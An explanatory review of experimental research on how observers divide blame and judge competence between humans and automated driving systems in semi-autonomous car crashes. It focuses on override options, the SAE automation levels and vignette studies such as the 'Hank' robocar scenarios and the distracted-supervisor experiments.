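# How a human override option changes judgements of responsibility and competence in semi-autonomous vehicles

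## What an override option is in a partly self-driving car

A semi-autonomous vehicle is a car that can steer, brake and accelerate by itself for part or all of a trip while a person inside can still take control. When such a car crashes, both the human and the machine could have acted differently, and people who hear about the crash have to decide how much to blame each. Psychologists and engineers have run experiments on how people do that. Much of this work examines the override option, which lets one driver, human or machine, replace the other's decision while the car is moving. Examples include a brake pedal that switches off the automation and software that brakes when the human has not.

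How much of a duty a driver has to use the override option depends on the kind of automation in the car.

### The SAE levels

The usual scale for driving automation comes from SAE International, a standards body for engineers in the aerospace and vehicle industries. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels by how the human and the system divide steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding when the automation cannot continue.

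| Level | What the system does while it is on | What the human must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | At most, gives warnings and momentary emergency help | Drive |
| 1, driver assistance | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Do the rest of the driving and supervise the system |
| 2, partial automation | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road, supervise, and take over at once whenever necessary |
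| 3, conditional automation | Does all of the driving, in limited conditions | Be ready to take over when the car requests it or when something on the car plainly breaks; no need to supervise |
| 4, high automation | Does all of the driving, in limited conditions, and reaches a safe stop by itself if it cannot go on | Nothing; the human is a passenger |
| 5, full automation | Does the same wherever a typical human could drive | Nothing |

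The step from Level 2 to Level 3 matters most when judging a crash. At Level 2, you are still driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering", according to the consumer version of the scale in SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022). At Level 3, you may look away from the road until the car sounds an alert.

Ford's BlueCruise is a current Level 2 system. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must keep their eyes on the road, according to TimesLIVE's *Ford to offer its first hands-off driver-assistance system in 2028* (2026). Level 3 systems are much rarer. The best known is Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, but S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) described its availability in April 2026 as very limited and expected Mercedes to drop it from that year's new versions of the S-Class and EQS. BMW was also withdrawing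 its Level 3 system from the 7 Series. Ford and General Motors both plan Level 3 systems for 2028. For now, a car owner's override option is likely to be the Level 2 kind, which requires the driver to supervise the system constantly.

A level applies to whichever feature is on at the time, though people often attach it to the whole car. The same car might offer Level 2 on the motorway and Level 4 in a car park. A level also describes the role that the manufacturer designed for the human, which people often mistake for what the human was actually doing. Under SAE International's definitions, a driver who ignores the road still has the role of driver, and a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still the person who is supposed to take over. SAE calls its levels "technical rather than legal", and they don't determine whether someone who fails in an assigned role deserves blame.

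### What counts as an override

In the simplest case, a driver takes over unprompted by steering, braking or pressing a button. Systems at Levels 1 to 3 are supposed to hand over control immediately, but systems at Levels 4 and 5 may delay. In SAE's examples, a car halfway round a tight bend may hand over gradually, as the driver's steering shows that they are properly back in the task, and a car in a fast, closely spaced convoy may leave the convoy first.

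In *Is partially automated driving, a bad idea?*, Banks, Eriksson and colleagues analysed video of twelve people driving a Tesla Model S on public roads in England with Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system. One driver's car sounded a collision alarm over a vehicle that was only waiting in a turning lane. The driver, whose hands were already on the wheel, overrode Autopilot and drove manually for the rest of the trip. Another driver wanted to see whether Autopilot would leave the main road by itself, but accidentally switched it off with a slight push on the wheel. That driver's hands kept hovering over the wheel while nobody was steering. A driver can therefore override the system without knowing it, a possibility that the scenarios in most experiments leave out.

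A takeover request comes from the car, which alerts the human to take over because its automation has reached a limit or developed a fault. A Level 3 system must give this alert early enough for the human to respond properly. In one of SAE's examples, a car with a failed radar sensor slows down and keeps driving for several seconds to give the human time to respond. Level 2 systems also give such alerts, and Banks and colleagues counted two "take over immediately" warnings in about eight hours of driving. But the human in a Level 2 car must step in when necessary, even without an alert.

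An emergency stop gives a passenger much less control. Some driverless vehicles have no steering wheel or pedals for a passenger to use, and SAE International mentions an emergency lever as one way passengers could still demand a stop. The system then pulls over if it can and otherwise stops in its path. The passenger can override the decision to keep going but cannot steer, so it would make little sense to fault them for not swerving around someone.

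Finally, a car may have a manual mode that nobody is using. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language companion to the SAE scale, distinguishes trips on which you must drive if the car prompts you from trips on which you may drive but never have to. On the second kind of trip, the human has an option even while manual mode is off, because they could have chosen to drive but let the machine do it instead. An observer may or may not hold that earlier choice against them.

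Either the human or the machine can hold the override. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) distinguish a shared-control car's primary driver, who drives, from its secondary driver, who monitors and can override. In a machine-human car, the machine drives and the human can override; Autopilot is their example. In a human-machine car, the human drives and the machine can override, as in Toyota's "Guardian Angel", which can take over to perform an emergency manoeuvre.

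These roles do not correspond to particular SAE levels. Automatic emergency braking overrides the driver only briefly, and SAE counts only sustained driving as automation, so a car with just this feature is at Level 0. Even specialists can get the levels wrong. Awad and colleagues list Autopilot at Level 3, but Banks and colleagues correctly put it at Level 2, because its driver has to watch the road.

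### One crash, several questions

Suppose a Level 2 car is driving through a town at 50 km/h. A pedestrian steps onto a crossing and the car fails to brake. The supervisor, who has been watching the road, realises this one second before the impact and tries to brake, but is too late. Asking who was responsible can mean asking several different questions, and their answers differ.

One question is whether the supervisor could have done anything. The supervisor had an override option, a working pedal. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) distinguish having such a means from being able to use it. In their view, that ability requires competence, skill and opportunity, including enough time to perceive the problem, choose an action and carry it out. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres in one second.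 On this occasion, the supervisor's ability to intervene in time was close to nil.

Causal responsibility is the judgement that an agent brought about the outcome, whether or not the agent deserves criticism. The machine's failure to brake is an obvious cause, but the supervisor's role is harder to judge. If nobody could have stopped the car in one second, reacting faster would have changed little, and an observer might not count the supervisor as a cause. Another observer might still count the supervisor's failure to intervene, because the supervisor's whole job was to catch such failures.

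Blame is the judgement that an agent deserves moral criticism for the outcome. An observer who is sure that the machine caused the injury may still find it odd to blame a machine, and might blame its manufacturer or nobody. Having only one second seems a good excuse for the supervisor, but it is not a complete one if the observer thinks the mistake came earlier, in trusting a system known to fail.

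Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or answer for it, and a person can be liable even if nobody blames them. Beckers and colleagues note that carmakers' terms of use currently assign liability to the human in a partly automated car. The terms require the human to stay vigilant and ready to take over at any time, with no exception for someone who had only one second to react.

Perceived competence is how good at driving an observer thinks an agent is in general. The details of the crash do not determine this. An observer could think that the supervisor is an excellent driver who had too little time to react, and also that the software drives better than most people even though it missed this pedestrian. Judging that someone could not have stopped in time is different from judging that they are a poor driver, which is a judgement of competence, but the two are easily confused.

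### How researchers measure these judgements

Nearly everything known about how observers judge such crashes comes from vignette studies, experiments in which participants read short stories that differ in one or a few details and then give ratings. Researchers assign the versions at random, so if the groups' average ratings differ by more than chance would produce, the changed detail is the likely reason.

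In a typical story from Awad and colleagues, a self-driving "robocar" with one passenger, Hank, rounds a bend on a two-lane mountain road. A man is walking in its lane, and its brakes fail. The car could move into the other lane, which is empty, but it stays in its own. Hank could override the car but doesn't, and the man dies. This is a missed intervention, in which the primary driver (here, the car) errs and the secondary driver (Hank) also errs by not overriding it. In the companion story, the man is walking in the other lane. The car correctly stays in its own lane, but Hank overrides it and swerves into him. This is a bad intervention, in which only the secondary driver errs. The researchers also swapped the roles of Hank and the car, or gave the car two human drivers or two programs, so that they could compare how people judge the same error when a human makes it and when a machine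 does.

After each story, participants rated each driver on a 100-point scale from "not blame-worthy" to "very blame-worthy". They rated the drivers separately, so the scores need not add up to 100, and both drivers can get 80, or 10. A score of 70 for the human therefore doesn't mean that the human gets 70 per cent of the blame, and it isn't an amount of punishment or damages. A single score means little by itself. The difference between two averages is more informative, such as the blame for a human and the blame for a machine that made the same mistake. Awad and colleagues allow that participants who blame the machine may really be blaming the company, or may be blaming the machine only in the sense that one blames a forest fire for driving people from their homes.

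Studies measure the other judgements on separate scales, and their wording varies. Awad and colleagues asked separately about blame and about causing the death, found no significant difference between the answers, and pooled them, so "blame" in their results is partly a rating of causal responsibility. They also asked how competent each driver was. Beckers and colleagues asked how far each party was "responsible for the accident", a deliberately broad phrase that covers legal, causal and moral responsibility. They also asked whether the human, whom they called Robyn, could take control and deal with the situation. This question measures ability to intervene, so a low rating is not evidence that Robyn usually drives badly.

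Vignettes give researchers this control, but they also have drawbacks. Participants know that the crash is invented, and Beckers and colleagues accept that people might react differently to a real one. The wording can also settle questions that would be open after a real crash. In the mountain road story, Hank "decided to not override", so readers know that he made a choice but not how long he had to make it. The supervisor in the town, who had one second and was moving a foot to the pedal, made no such choice. Results from stories like Hank's therefore apply most directly to people who could have acted. Researchers need other stories to test whether observers make allowances for people who could not.

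Public opinion about who is to blame for a crash matters partly because some members of the public will sit on juries. Awad and colleagues argue that if American courts are left to regulate these cars through injury claims, jurors' ordinary intuitions about humans and machines will shape how safe carmakers have to make them. Regulators respond to public pressure, which is weaker when the public thinks the human was at fault. Buyers are affected too, because manufacturers set prices to cover the liability they expect and charge more when they cannot predict it. Awad and colleagues also suggest that some people may come to prefer cars in which the machine would take the blame.

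All of this assumes that ratings carry over outside the survey, which is a large assumption. A participant reads a few paragraphs on a screen and moves a slider, while a juror hears evidence from both sides, gets instructions on the law from a judge, and has to agree on a verdict with other jurors.

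## How observers divide blame when human and machine share control

The stories about Hank and the robocar come from a set of five experiments with almost 5,000 American participants. Awad and colleagues reported three of them in a 2018 preprint. Two years later, Awad, Levine and colleagues analysed those three again and added two more in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. When only one driver errs, participants blame that driver, whether human or machine. When both err, they blame the human more. The size of this difference varies a lot with the story and the sample, and it nearly disappears in the sample closest to the American public. A separate and much larger effect appears when Hank has an override option and doesn't use it, which more than doubles his blame.

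### The cars, the stories and the participants

Awad, Levine and their colleagues compared six kinds of car. Hank drives an ordinary car alone in the first and is the only passenger in a fully automated car in the second. The next two are the shared-control cars, machine-human and human-machine. The last two each have a pair of drivers of the same kind: a "DuoCar", in which a man called John drives and Hank can override him, and a hypothetical empty robocar, in which one program, Robo-B, can override another, Robo-A. A machine makes the same error whether its partner is Hank or another machine, so any difference in blame must come from the partner.

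All the stories take place on the same mountain road, at the speed limit, and end in a death. In the human-machine versions, Hank drives and the robocar's software can override him, the reverse of the earlier examples. In the missed intervention, Hank wrongly stays in his lane and the software doesn't override him. In the bad intervention, Hank is right to stay in his lane, but the software overrides him and swerves into the man. When a car has a single driver, no one else can override the decision, so that driver alone makes the fatal choice.

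Each participant read about only one kind of car. In Studies 1 to 3 they read both a missed and a bad intervention, in random order, and the "blame" figures for those studies are the pooled ratings of blame and causal responsibility. In Studies 4 and 5, participants read only a missed intervention and rated only blame. (Studies 1 and 2 also included competence ratings, which came out about equal for humans and machines.)

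From Study 2 onwards, "the machine" meant the car for some participants and its manufacturer for others, and the researchers pooled those answers too.

| Study | Date | Participants | What they read about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | September 2017 | 786, Mechanical Turk | The four cars with two drivers |
| 2 | May 2017 | 779, Mechanical Turk | The shared-control cars and the two cars with one driver |
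| 3 | November 2016 | 973, Mechanical Turk | The same cars as in Study 2, in dilemmas where somebody dies whatever the drivers do |
| 4 | January 2019 | 375, Mechanical Turk | Missed interventions in shared-control cars, laid out as newspaper articles |
| 5 | March 2019 | 2,000, YouGov | The same articles as in Study 4 |

Participants recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, earned between 30 and 60 cents. For Studies 1 to 3, they had to copy a short paragraph from an image almost perfectly, which screens out people who click through without reading. For Study 5, the polling company YouGov interviewed 2,189 people and selected 2,000 who together matched the American population on age, gender, race and education.

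The numbering does not follow the dates. The dilemmas came first, before the simpler stories, and the newspaper versions came last.

### When only one driver errs

Observers put most of the blame on a driver who wrongly overrode the other. In Study 1, Hank got 86.9 blame points for overriding a machine that was driving correctly, and the machine got 83.9 for doing the same to Hank. The driver who had done nothing wrong got between 16 and 20. In Study 2, drivers who were alone in the car got similar scores for a fatal swerve, with 84.5 for Hank and 80.6 for the machine.

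The researchers also used a regression to estimate how much each feature of a story added to the rating. Making the error added 64 points in Study 1 and 58 in Study 2. Being human added two or three points, which was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

Participants were willing to blame a machine. When one killed someone through its own mistake, they rated its blame in the mid-80s on a scale that stops at 100. Any explanation of the results for missed interventions has to be consistent with this. However, ratings so close to the top of the scale left little room for a moderate difference between human and machine to appear.

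Observers blamed the machine more than Hank in only one kind of shared-control car, the human-machine car, and only after a bad intervention by the machine. Awad and colleagues explain this by the division of labour. In a human-machine car, the machine has the job of correcting Hank, but nobody has the job of correcting the machine. In a machine-human car, Hank is there to catch the machine's mistakes, so a fatal error by the machine is also a missed chance for Hank to prevent it, at least in stories where he had time to act.

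### When both drivers err

After a missed intervention, both drivers have made the same mistake, but participants in Study 1 blamed Hank, the human, more than the machine, whether he was driving or only monitoring. In the human-machine car, where Hank drove, he received 77.7 points of blame and the machine 53.5. In the machine-human car, where he monitored, he received 72.7 and the machine 57.2.

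Cars with two human drivers or two machine drivers help show where the difference comes from. As secondary driver, Hank got 72.7 points with a machine for a partner and 74.0 with John, so his partner hardly mattered. The machine's score depended much more on its partner. Two programs that made the mistake together got about 68 points each. A machine got 10.8 points less than that as driver when Hank was the monitor (95 per cent confidence interval 6.6 to 15), and 14.6 points less as monitor when Hank was the driver. Awad and Levine conclude that the gap arises mainly because observers blame a machine less when a human shares control.

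A small part of the gap may have nothing to do with sharing control, because the pair of programs also received about six points less blame than the pair of humans. But Study 2 offers little support for this explanation. When Hank and the machine each made the same mistake while alone in control, Hank received 75.7 points and the machine 75.6.

Before running the studies, the researchers had reason to think participants might blame the primary driver more, for contributing most to the outcome, or the secondary driver more, for having had the last chance to prevent it. Neither pattern held across all the studies. Secondary drivers received two points less blame than primary drivers in Study 1 and about seven points less in Study 2, but two points more in the dilemmas and about the same amount in the newspaper studies.

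### What an unused override option adds

None of this yet isolates the override option, because in every shared-control car somebody has one. For that, the best comparison is between the fully automated car and the machine-human car in Study 2. In both, Hank is the only passenger, the robocar's brakes fail, it stays in its lane, and a man dies. Only in the machine-human car could Hank have overridden it. These are the average ratings from the preprint, with the two other cars from the same study:

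| Car in the missed intervention | Hank | Machine | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car, Hank drives alone | 75.7 | 36.3 | 112.0 |
| Human-machine car | 72.8 | 48.5 | 121.3 |
| Machine-human car | 70.2 | 59.5 | 129.7 |
| Fully automated car | 32.6 | 75.6 | 108.2 |

Participants give Hank 32.6 points of blame when he is a passenger in the fully automated car, with no override, and 70.2 when he has one, a rise of 37.6. The machine's blame falls from 75.6 to 59.5, a drop of 16.1. Total blame rises by 21.5 points, so most of Hank's extra blame is new rather than shifted from the machine.

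Participants also judged Hank almost as harshly for letting the machine's error stand as for making the same mistake while driving the car himself. His score of 70.2 as a passenger is within six points of his score as the driver.

Hank may get as much as 32.6 points in a car he could not control because, as Awad and colleagues suggest, people see a passenger as accepting some responsibility just by getting in. Some of his score may also come from a habit of using the slider, since drivers who did everything right in the bad interventions still got around 20. The ordinary car and its maker probably get 36.3 points because the brakes fail in that story. In the bad-intervention story, where the brakes don't fail, the figure is only 17.6.

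The same table also shows the effect of giving the machine the override. From the ordinary car to the human-machine car, the machine's blame rises by 12.2 points and Hank's falls by three, a drop within the margin of error. An unused override therefore added about three times as much blame to the human as to the machine. The comparison is slightly uneven because the machine already received some blame in the ordinary car for the failed brakes, but that seems unlikely to account for the whole difference.

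Study 3 also compares Hank's blame in the two kinds of car. In the dilemma version of the missed intervention, five men are in the car's lane and one is in the other, and the car stays on course and kills the five. Hank gets 19.1 points of blame in the fully automated car and 41.6 in the machine-human car, so his blame again more than doubles. The machine's blame barely changes, from 35.5 to 36.7. The rise in Hank's blame in Study 2 therefore looks better supported than the fall in the machine's. The paper does not make clear whether the researchers assigned people at random between cars with one driver and cars with two in Study 3, so this comparison deserves somewhat less weight than the one in Study 2.

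The 37.6 points can't be read as the effect of an override option alone, because the machine-human story adds several things to the fully automated one. Readers learn that Hank could override the robocar, that the man will live if Hank does and die if he doesn't, and that "Hank decided to not override." The comparison therefore changes both what Hank could do and what he chose to do. Deliberately letting a man die is bad enough to draw a lot of blame by itself, and these data don't show how much of the 37.6 points comes from that choice and how much from having the option.

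Study 2 measures the combined effect of having an override and knowingly leaving it unused. Separating the two would take at least one more story, in which Hank has an override but never makes a decision about it, perhaps because he hasn't noticed the man. If his blame rating stayed near 70, the option alone would account for most of the increase from 33, whereas a fall back towards 33 would mean participants had been reacting to his choice.

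The result is more striking because the story calls Hank a passenger and never mentions a duty to watch the road. A Level 2 driver, who has that duty, might get more blame than he did.

### How large the gap between human and machine is

The paper's title is about the other comparison, between Hank and the machine when both have erred in a shared-control car. The gap below is the published regression's estimate of how many more points the human received than the machine. The ranges are approximate 95 per cent confidence intervals, calculated from the published standard errors.

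| Study | Human-machine gap after a missed intervention | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
| 1, cars with two drivers | 16.9 | 14.7 to 19.2 |
| 2, shared-control and one-driver cars | 17.5 | 14.5 to 20.5 |
| 3, dilemmas | 3.6 | 1.9 to 5.2 |
| 4, newspaper articles | 10.7 | 6.5 to 15.0 |
| 5, newspaper articles, national sample | 2.6 | 0.9 to 4.3 |

All five estimates are in the same direction, and each would rarely arise by chance alone. But the largest is more than six times the smallest, so it is hard to say that the effect has a single size.

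The 17-point gap in the early studies is an average across different types of car. In Study 1, the gap was 24 points for the human-machine car and 16 for the machine-human car, and in Study 2 it was 24 and 11. Cars with Autopilot or similar systems are machine-human cars, so the smaller figures apply to them.

In the dilemmas, the gap and nearly all the other effects were smaller. After a bad intervention, making the error added only 12 points, compared with about 60 in the simpler stories. After a missed intervention, both drivers in the shared-control cars got around 40. Participants apparently did not see staying in lane as a clear mistake when swerving would kill somebody else. That hesitation has official support from a German ethics commission on automated driving, which, as Awad and Levine note, has said that designers must not offset one victim against another.

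The result for the dilemmas also changed between the two versions of the paper. In the preprint, Awad and colleagues reported no effect of driver type in Study 3 and warned that their findings might not extend to dilemmas. In the published paper, the effect is statistically significant, and they suggest that the findings may extend to dilemmas. Both versions use the same experiment, but the published analysis leaves out the participants who had rated the car's programmer, reducing the sample from 586 to 389. The preprint also used a strict threshold, counting a result as significant only if chance would produce it less than one per cent of the time.

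A less obvious change, to the regression, mattered most. The preprint's regression had an extra term that let the gap differ between primary and secondary drivers, so the 2.3-point gap it reported as not significant compares only Hank as primary driver with the machine as primary driver. Averaging the preprint's own means over both roles gives a gap of 3.7 points, almost identical to the published 3.6. The results differed because the ratings were summarised differently, since the ratings themselves had hardly changed. Study 3 is best read as showing a small gap.

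Studies 4 and 5 are harder to reconcile, because participants read the same mock articles and answered the same questions. Participants on Mechanical Turk gave Hank 10.7 points more than the machine, while the national sample gave him only 2.6 more, and the two ranges do not overlap. Most of the change was in the machine's score, which was about 61 on Mechanical Turk and 66 in the national sample. Hank's was about 72 and 69. The most obvious difference between the studies is who took part. The national sample had a median age of 49, against 32 or 33 in the earlier Mechanical Turk studies, and 30 per cent had a bachelor's degree, against just over half. The researchers collected no such details in Study 4 and assumed that its participants were similar to the earlier ones.

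Awad and Levine also split the national sample by age, religion, education and other characteristics. In 33 of the 40 subgroups, the average leaned towards blaming the human. The subgroups overlap, since one person can be retired, married and Republican, and many of the differences are tiny. The breakdown makes it unlikely that one unusual group produced the overall result, but it doesn't show that the effect is large.

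*Semi-Autonomous Cars*, a press release about the paper from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that respondents were "more likely" to blame the human when both drivers erred. That wording suggests a count of people, but the researchers compared average ratings. An average difference of 2.6 points out of 100 could arise even if many participants blamed the machine more or blamed both equally. Study 5 is the best of the five studies for judging how the American public would react, and its participants blamed human and machine almost equally.

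Studies 4 and 5 had no fully automated car, so they don't show how much the national sample would have blamed Hank if he had no override. The small gap between his blame and the machine's in Study 5 therefore doesn't mean that the override option has a small effect on the public. If the sample had given him about 33 points without an override, as in Study 2, the option and his decision would still have roughly doubled his blame, even though he and the machine received nearly equal blame. In these experiments, only the Mechanical Turk participants provide evidence that an unused override adds so much to Hank's blame.

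### How far Hank's story resembles a real crash

Awad and Levine discuss two limits of their method. First, participants know the crash is invented. The researchers consider this less of a problem than it sounds, because the research that finds big differences between invented and real situations is mostly about what people would do themselves, whereas these participants were judging somebody else. Second, participants saw only a short text, without the publicity that follows a real crash. Upsetting details, opinion pieces and community leaders can all change whom people blame.

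The researchers argue that the results carry over anyway, citing the fatal crashes of a Tesla on Autopilot in 2016 and an Uber test car in 2018. In both cases neither the human nor the machine acted in time, and the press focused on the human. A rumour spread that the Tesla driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, but investigators later found no evidence of this. The crashes are suggestive but weak support. There are only two of them, and they aren't an independent test of the answer because the researchers also use them to introduce the question.

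A bigger worry is that Hank seems to have unlimited time to decide. The story pauses while the robocar makes its choice, describes what each option would lead to, and then pauses again while Hank decides whether to intervene. A real supervisor may have only a second or two, so hardly any real failures to intervene are decisions in the way Hank's is.

The driving situation in the scene is also simple, since the car only has to move into an empty lane. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, found that people assign more blame for mistakes in simple situations than in new or complicated ones, whether the driver is human or machine. A harder scene would probably lower the ratings for both Hank and the machine. Whether it would also narrow the gap between them is unclear, because people might make more allowance for a flustered human than for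 a computer, or might expect less of the computer.

Nobody seems to have rerun the Hank stories in 2025 or 2026, but Mei, Cannon and colleagues (2025), including Awad, ran a related test in another country. *Public trust and blame attribution in human-AI interactions* surveyed 301 people in Britain and then a nationally representative sample of 988. Participants read about one of three arrangements, for both driving and air traffic control. In the first, the AI was a tool that did calculations for a human, who misjudged a situation because the tool had miscalculated. In the second, the AI was a trainee, and its human supervisor failed to step in when it got something wrong. In the third, the AI was a manager that ran everything without human intervention and made the mistake itself. Participants then rated how much each party was to blame, from 1 to 10.

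Observers blamed the human more than the AI only when the human was supervising the AI as a trainee. When the AI acted as a tool or a manager, they blamed the AI more. The pattern held in both samples and for both kinds of work. It fits with Study 2, where Hank received far less blame than the machine when he was a passenger, but more when he could step in. It also suggests that the effect is not limited to Americans or to cars.

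The match is only approximate. Mei and colleagues changed what went wrong as well as who was in charge, so part of the difference could come from the failure itself. They labelled the trainee arrangement Level 3, but it required the human to supervise, which is closer to SAE's Level 2. Calling the AI a trainee also makes the human a teacher, whereas Hank was only a passenger with an override. People tend to hold teachers responsible for a learner's mistakes in any case.

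## Blame for an override that was not used or could not be used in time

Few people in real automated cars get to make a decision like Hank's. Some have let the car drive and are doing something else when it fails, and others are supervising but notice the danger too late. A passenger in a driverless taxi may have no controls at all. Observers hold all these people partly responsible, though to very different degrees. Philosophers and engineers have argued that much of this blame is unfair.

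### A manual mode that nobody is using

Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024), in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, came closest to isolating the effect of an override option. In their stories, a machine working by itself makes a harmful mistake. Some participants read that the human could have switched the machine to manual mode, and others read that it had no manual mode. Unlike Hank, nobody in these stories decides to let the harm happen.

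The researchers first tested whether people want a manual mode by offering 97 Americans a choice between cars that could drive themselves without supervision and were identical except that one had a manual mode and cost 10 per cent more. They told participants that automated driving had a better safety record than human driving, was faster and caused less wear. Most still wanted the manual mode, whether or not they already owned a car with automated features, according to *The Illusion of Control*, a physician's summary of the paper (Dinerstein, 2024).

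People in this study said they would pay for a feature that, according to the later studies, exposes them to more blame. The result doesn't show that they expect to save themselves in an emergency, because nobody spent any money and there are ordinary reasons to want a steering wheel, such as a farm track that the software can't handle.

The main test used a story set in 2035, in which somebody buys a type of fully automated car that is safer than human drivers. The car swerves into traffic by mistake and hits another car, destroying both and badly injuring both drivers. Half of the 136 Norwegian participants read that the car could only drive itself. The other half read that it also had a manual mode, but that the owner had chosen the automated one. Participants used seven-point scales to rate the owner's moral responsibility, how much criticism and punishment the owner deserved, and how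 angry they felt. They also rated how liable the owner and the manufacturer were for the victims' losses.

Participants condemned the owner more and held the manufacturer less liable when the car had a manual mode, but they still held the manufacturer more liable than the owner. People who owned cars with some automated driving, such as Teslas, responded in the same way, so the effect doesn't seem to come from unfamiliarity with the technology. Dinerstein gives the direction of these differences but not their size, so it is unclear whether a manual mode has an effect close to the 37.6 points that Hank's unused override added.

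Arnestad and colleagues then repeated the test with three machines that have nothing to do with cars, again with Norwegian participants:

- A surgical robot removing a cancerous prostate mistakes a healthy artery for a tumour, and the patient dies.
- An AI radiologist takes an early tumour for healthy tissue, and the patient eventually dies.
- A financial planner leaves a widow's account to a stock-picking program, which puts all her money into one company. The company declares bankruptcy hours later.

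Each time, participants blamed the human more if there was a manual mode, and held the manufacturer or hospital less liable, though still more liable than the human. These repetitions make it unlikely that the result depends on something specific to driving. They also differ in how much time the human has to intervene. A surgeon might have moments to stop a robot from cutting an artery, whereas a radiologist could look at the same scan again the next day. However, the surgeon, the radiologist and the planner all have professional duties to the person harmed, and the owner of a self-driving car has no comparable duty to supervise it.

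In the last study, 454 Americans read about a fully automated car that injured a child. The researchers varied whether the car had a manual mode and whether its AI was as likely as a human to make a mistake or less likely. Participants blamed the human more when the car had a manual mode, and they still blamed the human when the AI was the better driver. This seems odd, because a person who wants to avoid hurting a child should choose whichever driver makes fewer mistakes.

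Arnestad and colleagues conclude that observers blame people for having the option to take control, even when those people lack the time or ability to use it. The swerving-car story is better evidence that having the option attracts blame than that it does so even when the person can't use it. Participants have to guess from the story, as Dinerstein quotes it, how long the owner had. Most would probably imagine a sudden swerve that nobody could correct, but some might picture an owner who could have grabbed the wheel.

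Besides the override option, the two versions of the story differ in whether the owner chose to let the machine drive. The owner of the car with a manual mode made that choice, while the other owner had no such choice after buying the car. Participants may have blamed the first owner for choosing the automated mode, and not for failing to act in the last second. This difference is hard to remove, because a car with two modes has to be in one of them when it crashes.

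### A driver who was too distracted to take over

Beckers and colleagues measured the human's ability to intervene, which participants in the manual-mode studies had to imagine. In their scenario, a driver named Robyn is supervising a partially automated car that has driven without trouble for a long time. The car encounters a situation it can't handle and alerts Robyn to take over immediately. Robyn fails to do so, and the car crashes.

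The researchers recruited 250 people with driving licences through Prolific, an online research platform, and showed each of them one of five versions. In one, Robyn is watching the road. In two others, Robyn is distracted for a few seconds, either looking away to find a podcast or thinking about what to have for dinner. In the last two, Robyn spends a few minutes reading news articles on the car's screen or is lost in a daydream about holiday plans. Beckers and colleagues count the podcast and the news as intentional distractions, and the dinner and the daydream as unintentional.

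Participants first rated how aware Robyn would be of the situation and whether Robyn could take control and deal with it. Then they rated how responsible Robyn, the car and the manufacturer were for the accident. The figures below are approximate averages out of 100, calculated from the published regression.

| What Robyn was doing | Awareness | Ability to take control | Robyn's responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
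| Watching the road | 81 | 75 | 73 |
| Distracted for a short time | 38 | 45 | 82 |
| Distracted for a long time | 31 | 37 | 90 |

Participants rated a distracted Robyn about 35 points less able to take over than an attentive one, but about 13 points more responsible. The eight-point difference in responsibility between short and long distractions could easily be chance. Participants rated the manufacturer about 56 points less responsible than Robyn, and the car about 65 points less. They did not rate either one more responsible when Robyn was distracted.

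In the regression, which controlled for the type of distraction, each extra point of perceived ability was associated with 0.07 of a point more responsibility. At that rate, a participant who thought Robyn 50 points less able would hold Robyn only 3.5 points less responsible, an effect not statistically distinguishable from zero. Even at the upper end of the 99 per cent confidence interval, the reduction would be about 12 points, so observers made at most a small allowance for inability.

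Beckers and colleagues think a driver's responsibility should be no greater than the driver's ability to control the car, so a driver rated 40 for ability should be rated at most 40 for responsibility. This is hard to justify because it treats points on two differently labelled sliders as the same quantity. Their criticism would still hold under the weaker idea that less ability should mean noticeably less responsibility, because participants' ratings don't follow that either.

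The ratings would be less puzzling if observers treated Robyn's distraction as both an excuse, because it reduces Robyn's ability, and a fault, because Robyn was supposed to be supervising. They would then lower their ratings for the excuse and raise them for the fault. A better test would be a driver who does nothing wrong but has no chance of taking over. The attentive Robyn comes closest, but participants thought this Robyn could probably have coped, rating the driver's ability at about 75 on average. None of the five versions therefore shows observers blaming somebody they considered both careful and helpless. Beckers and colleagues describe the crash as one that the driver could not reasonably avoid, but they base this on research about real drivers, and their participants did not fully share that view.

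Mind-wandering is the next best test, because people don't choose to daydream. Participants held Robyn about as responsible when daydreaming as when reading the news or looking for a podcast. The difference was around four points and could have been due to chance. Beckers and colleagues aren't sure that participants noticed the distinction, because participants gave similar reasons in both cases. The published descriptions also put the long daydream at "a few seconds", the same as the short distraction. If participants read those words, they had little reason to treat the long daydream as worse.

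People do sometimes excuse those who could not have prevented a harm. Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2024), in *Moral reasoning in a digital age*, studied blame for wrong high-risk decisions made with an AI's help, using the example of an AI that identifies wild mushrooms. How much participants blamed each party depended on how far they thought it was obliged to prevent the mistake and capable of preventing it. But a mushroom picker, unlike Robyn, has no instruction manual requiring constant supervision. That obligation may have mattered so much in Robyn's case that people gave little weight to whether Robyn could have prevented the harm.

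Participants' written reasons were consistent with this. Most said that Robyn was supposed to supervise and not get distracted, that Robyn had freely chosen to buy or drive this kind of car, or that the manual explains what a driver has to do. The few who mentioned that people are easily distracted and react slowly held Robyn less responsible. Participants who criticised the car's design also assigned less responsibility to Robyn and more to the manufacturer. In *Who's to blame when partially automated vehicles crash?*, a summary for the British Psychological Society, Young (2022) notes that many participants thought Robyn should have anticipated that the automation could fail.

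The sample may partly explain this. Its median age was 25, and 201 of the 250 people recruited had never or rarely driven a partially automated car. People who have spent hours supervising one may know better how hard the task is.

### How well people can supervise a car

The participants expected Robyn to supervise the car constantly, but decades of research suggest that people are bad at this. Manual drivers have to keep steering, which keeps some of their attention on the road, whereas a supervisor has long stretches with nothing to do except watch a machine that rarely makes mistakes. Beckers and colleagues report from the research literature that drivers in that position pick up their phones, and that even when they don't, their minds wander. They may not notice this because it is unintentional. Highly trained pilots also struggle to supervise an autopilot for long periods.

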